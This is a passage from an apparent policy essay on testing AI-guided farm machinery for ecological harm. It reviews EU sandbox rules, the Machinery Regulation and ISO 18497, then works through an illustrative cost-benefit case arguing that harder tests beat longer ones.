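The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system for a limited time. These are legal arrangements rather than physical sites, and developers join them voluntarily. A national authority could run one together with a test farm, which would come close to the 2022 proposal, but it is not required to take soil samples.

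The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, mainly protects people's safety. It requires an outside assessment for certain safety functions that rely on machine learning. Its environmental requirements cover machines that apply pesticides. Manufacturers must test that these machines deliver the right dose and limit drift. Of all these rules, this requirement comes closest to a test for ecological harm. But a sprayer could probably pass by delivering the right dose where the software directed it, even if the software had mistaken a wildflower for a weed or missed half the pigweeds.

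ISO (2024) published a new edition of ISO 18497, the international standard for autonomous farm machines, with design principles for partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous machinery. Other parts of the standard cover obstacle protection and verification and validation methods. The standard's stated subject is safety, and the scopes of these parts don't mention soil, water or wild species. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

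So apart from the tests for pesticide machines, none of these rules requires developers to test for ecological harm before release. Environmental law still applies on the farm, including limits on nitrogen and on where pesticides may go, but it mostly binds the farmer, who may have no way to check the dose the software set.

### The harvests lost by waiting

If a system really does raise yields or cut fertiliser use, each year that testing delays it means smaller harvests or more pollution than necessary. Existing farming also does harm, since many farmers already apply too much nitrogen. Long trials favour large companies, because a small one may run out of money before the second season.

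Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the extra time is to reveal a fault. Suppose a system earns farmers €30 per hectare a year, but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that appears in dry years and would eventually cost €600 per hectare. One more year of ordinary testing has a 10% chance of being dry. Even if a dry year always exposed the fault, the extra year would prevent an average loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × €600 = €6 per hectare. The delay would not be worthwhile in this case, because farmers would lose €30 per hectare in benefits.

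Using rain shelters during the season already planned would work much better than testing for longer. If the shelters exposed the fault seven times out of ten, they would prevent an average loss of €42 without any delay. These figures are invented, but they suggest that harder tests are usually worth more than longer ones.

The result changes when the damage is lasting. If the fault could cost €6,000 per hectare, for instance by making the soil too salty, the extra year of testing would prevent an average loss of €60, more than the €30 it costs. That is a reason to reserve long trials and moratoria for systems that could do lasting damage over large areas, such as irrigation controllers drawing on a shared aquifer. A weeding robot that uproots a few beets can go on sale in stages after one demanding season, so that the first farmers benefit while testing continues.
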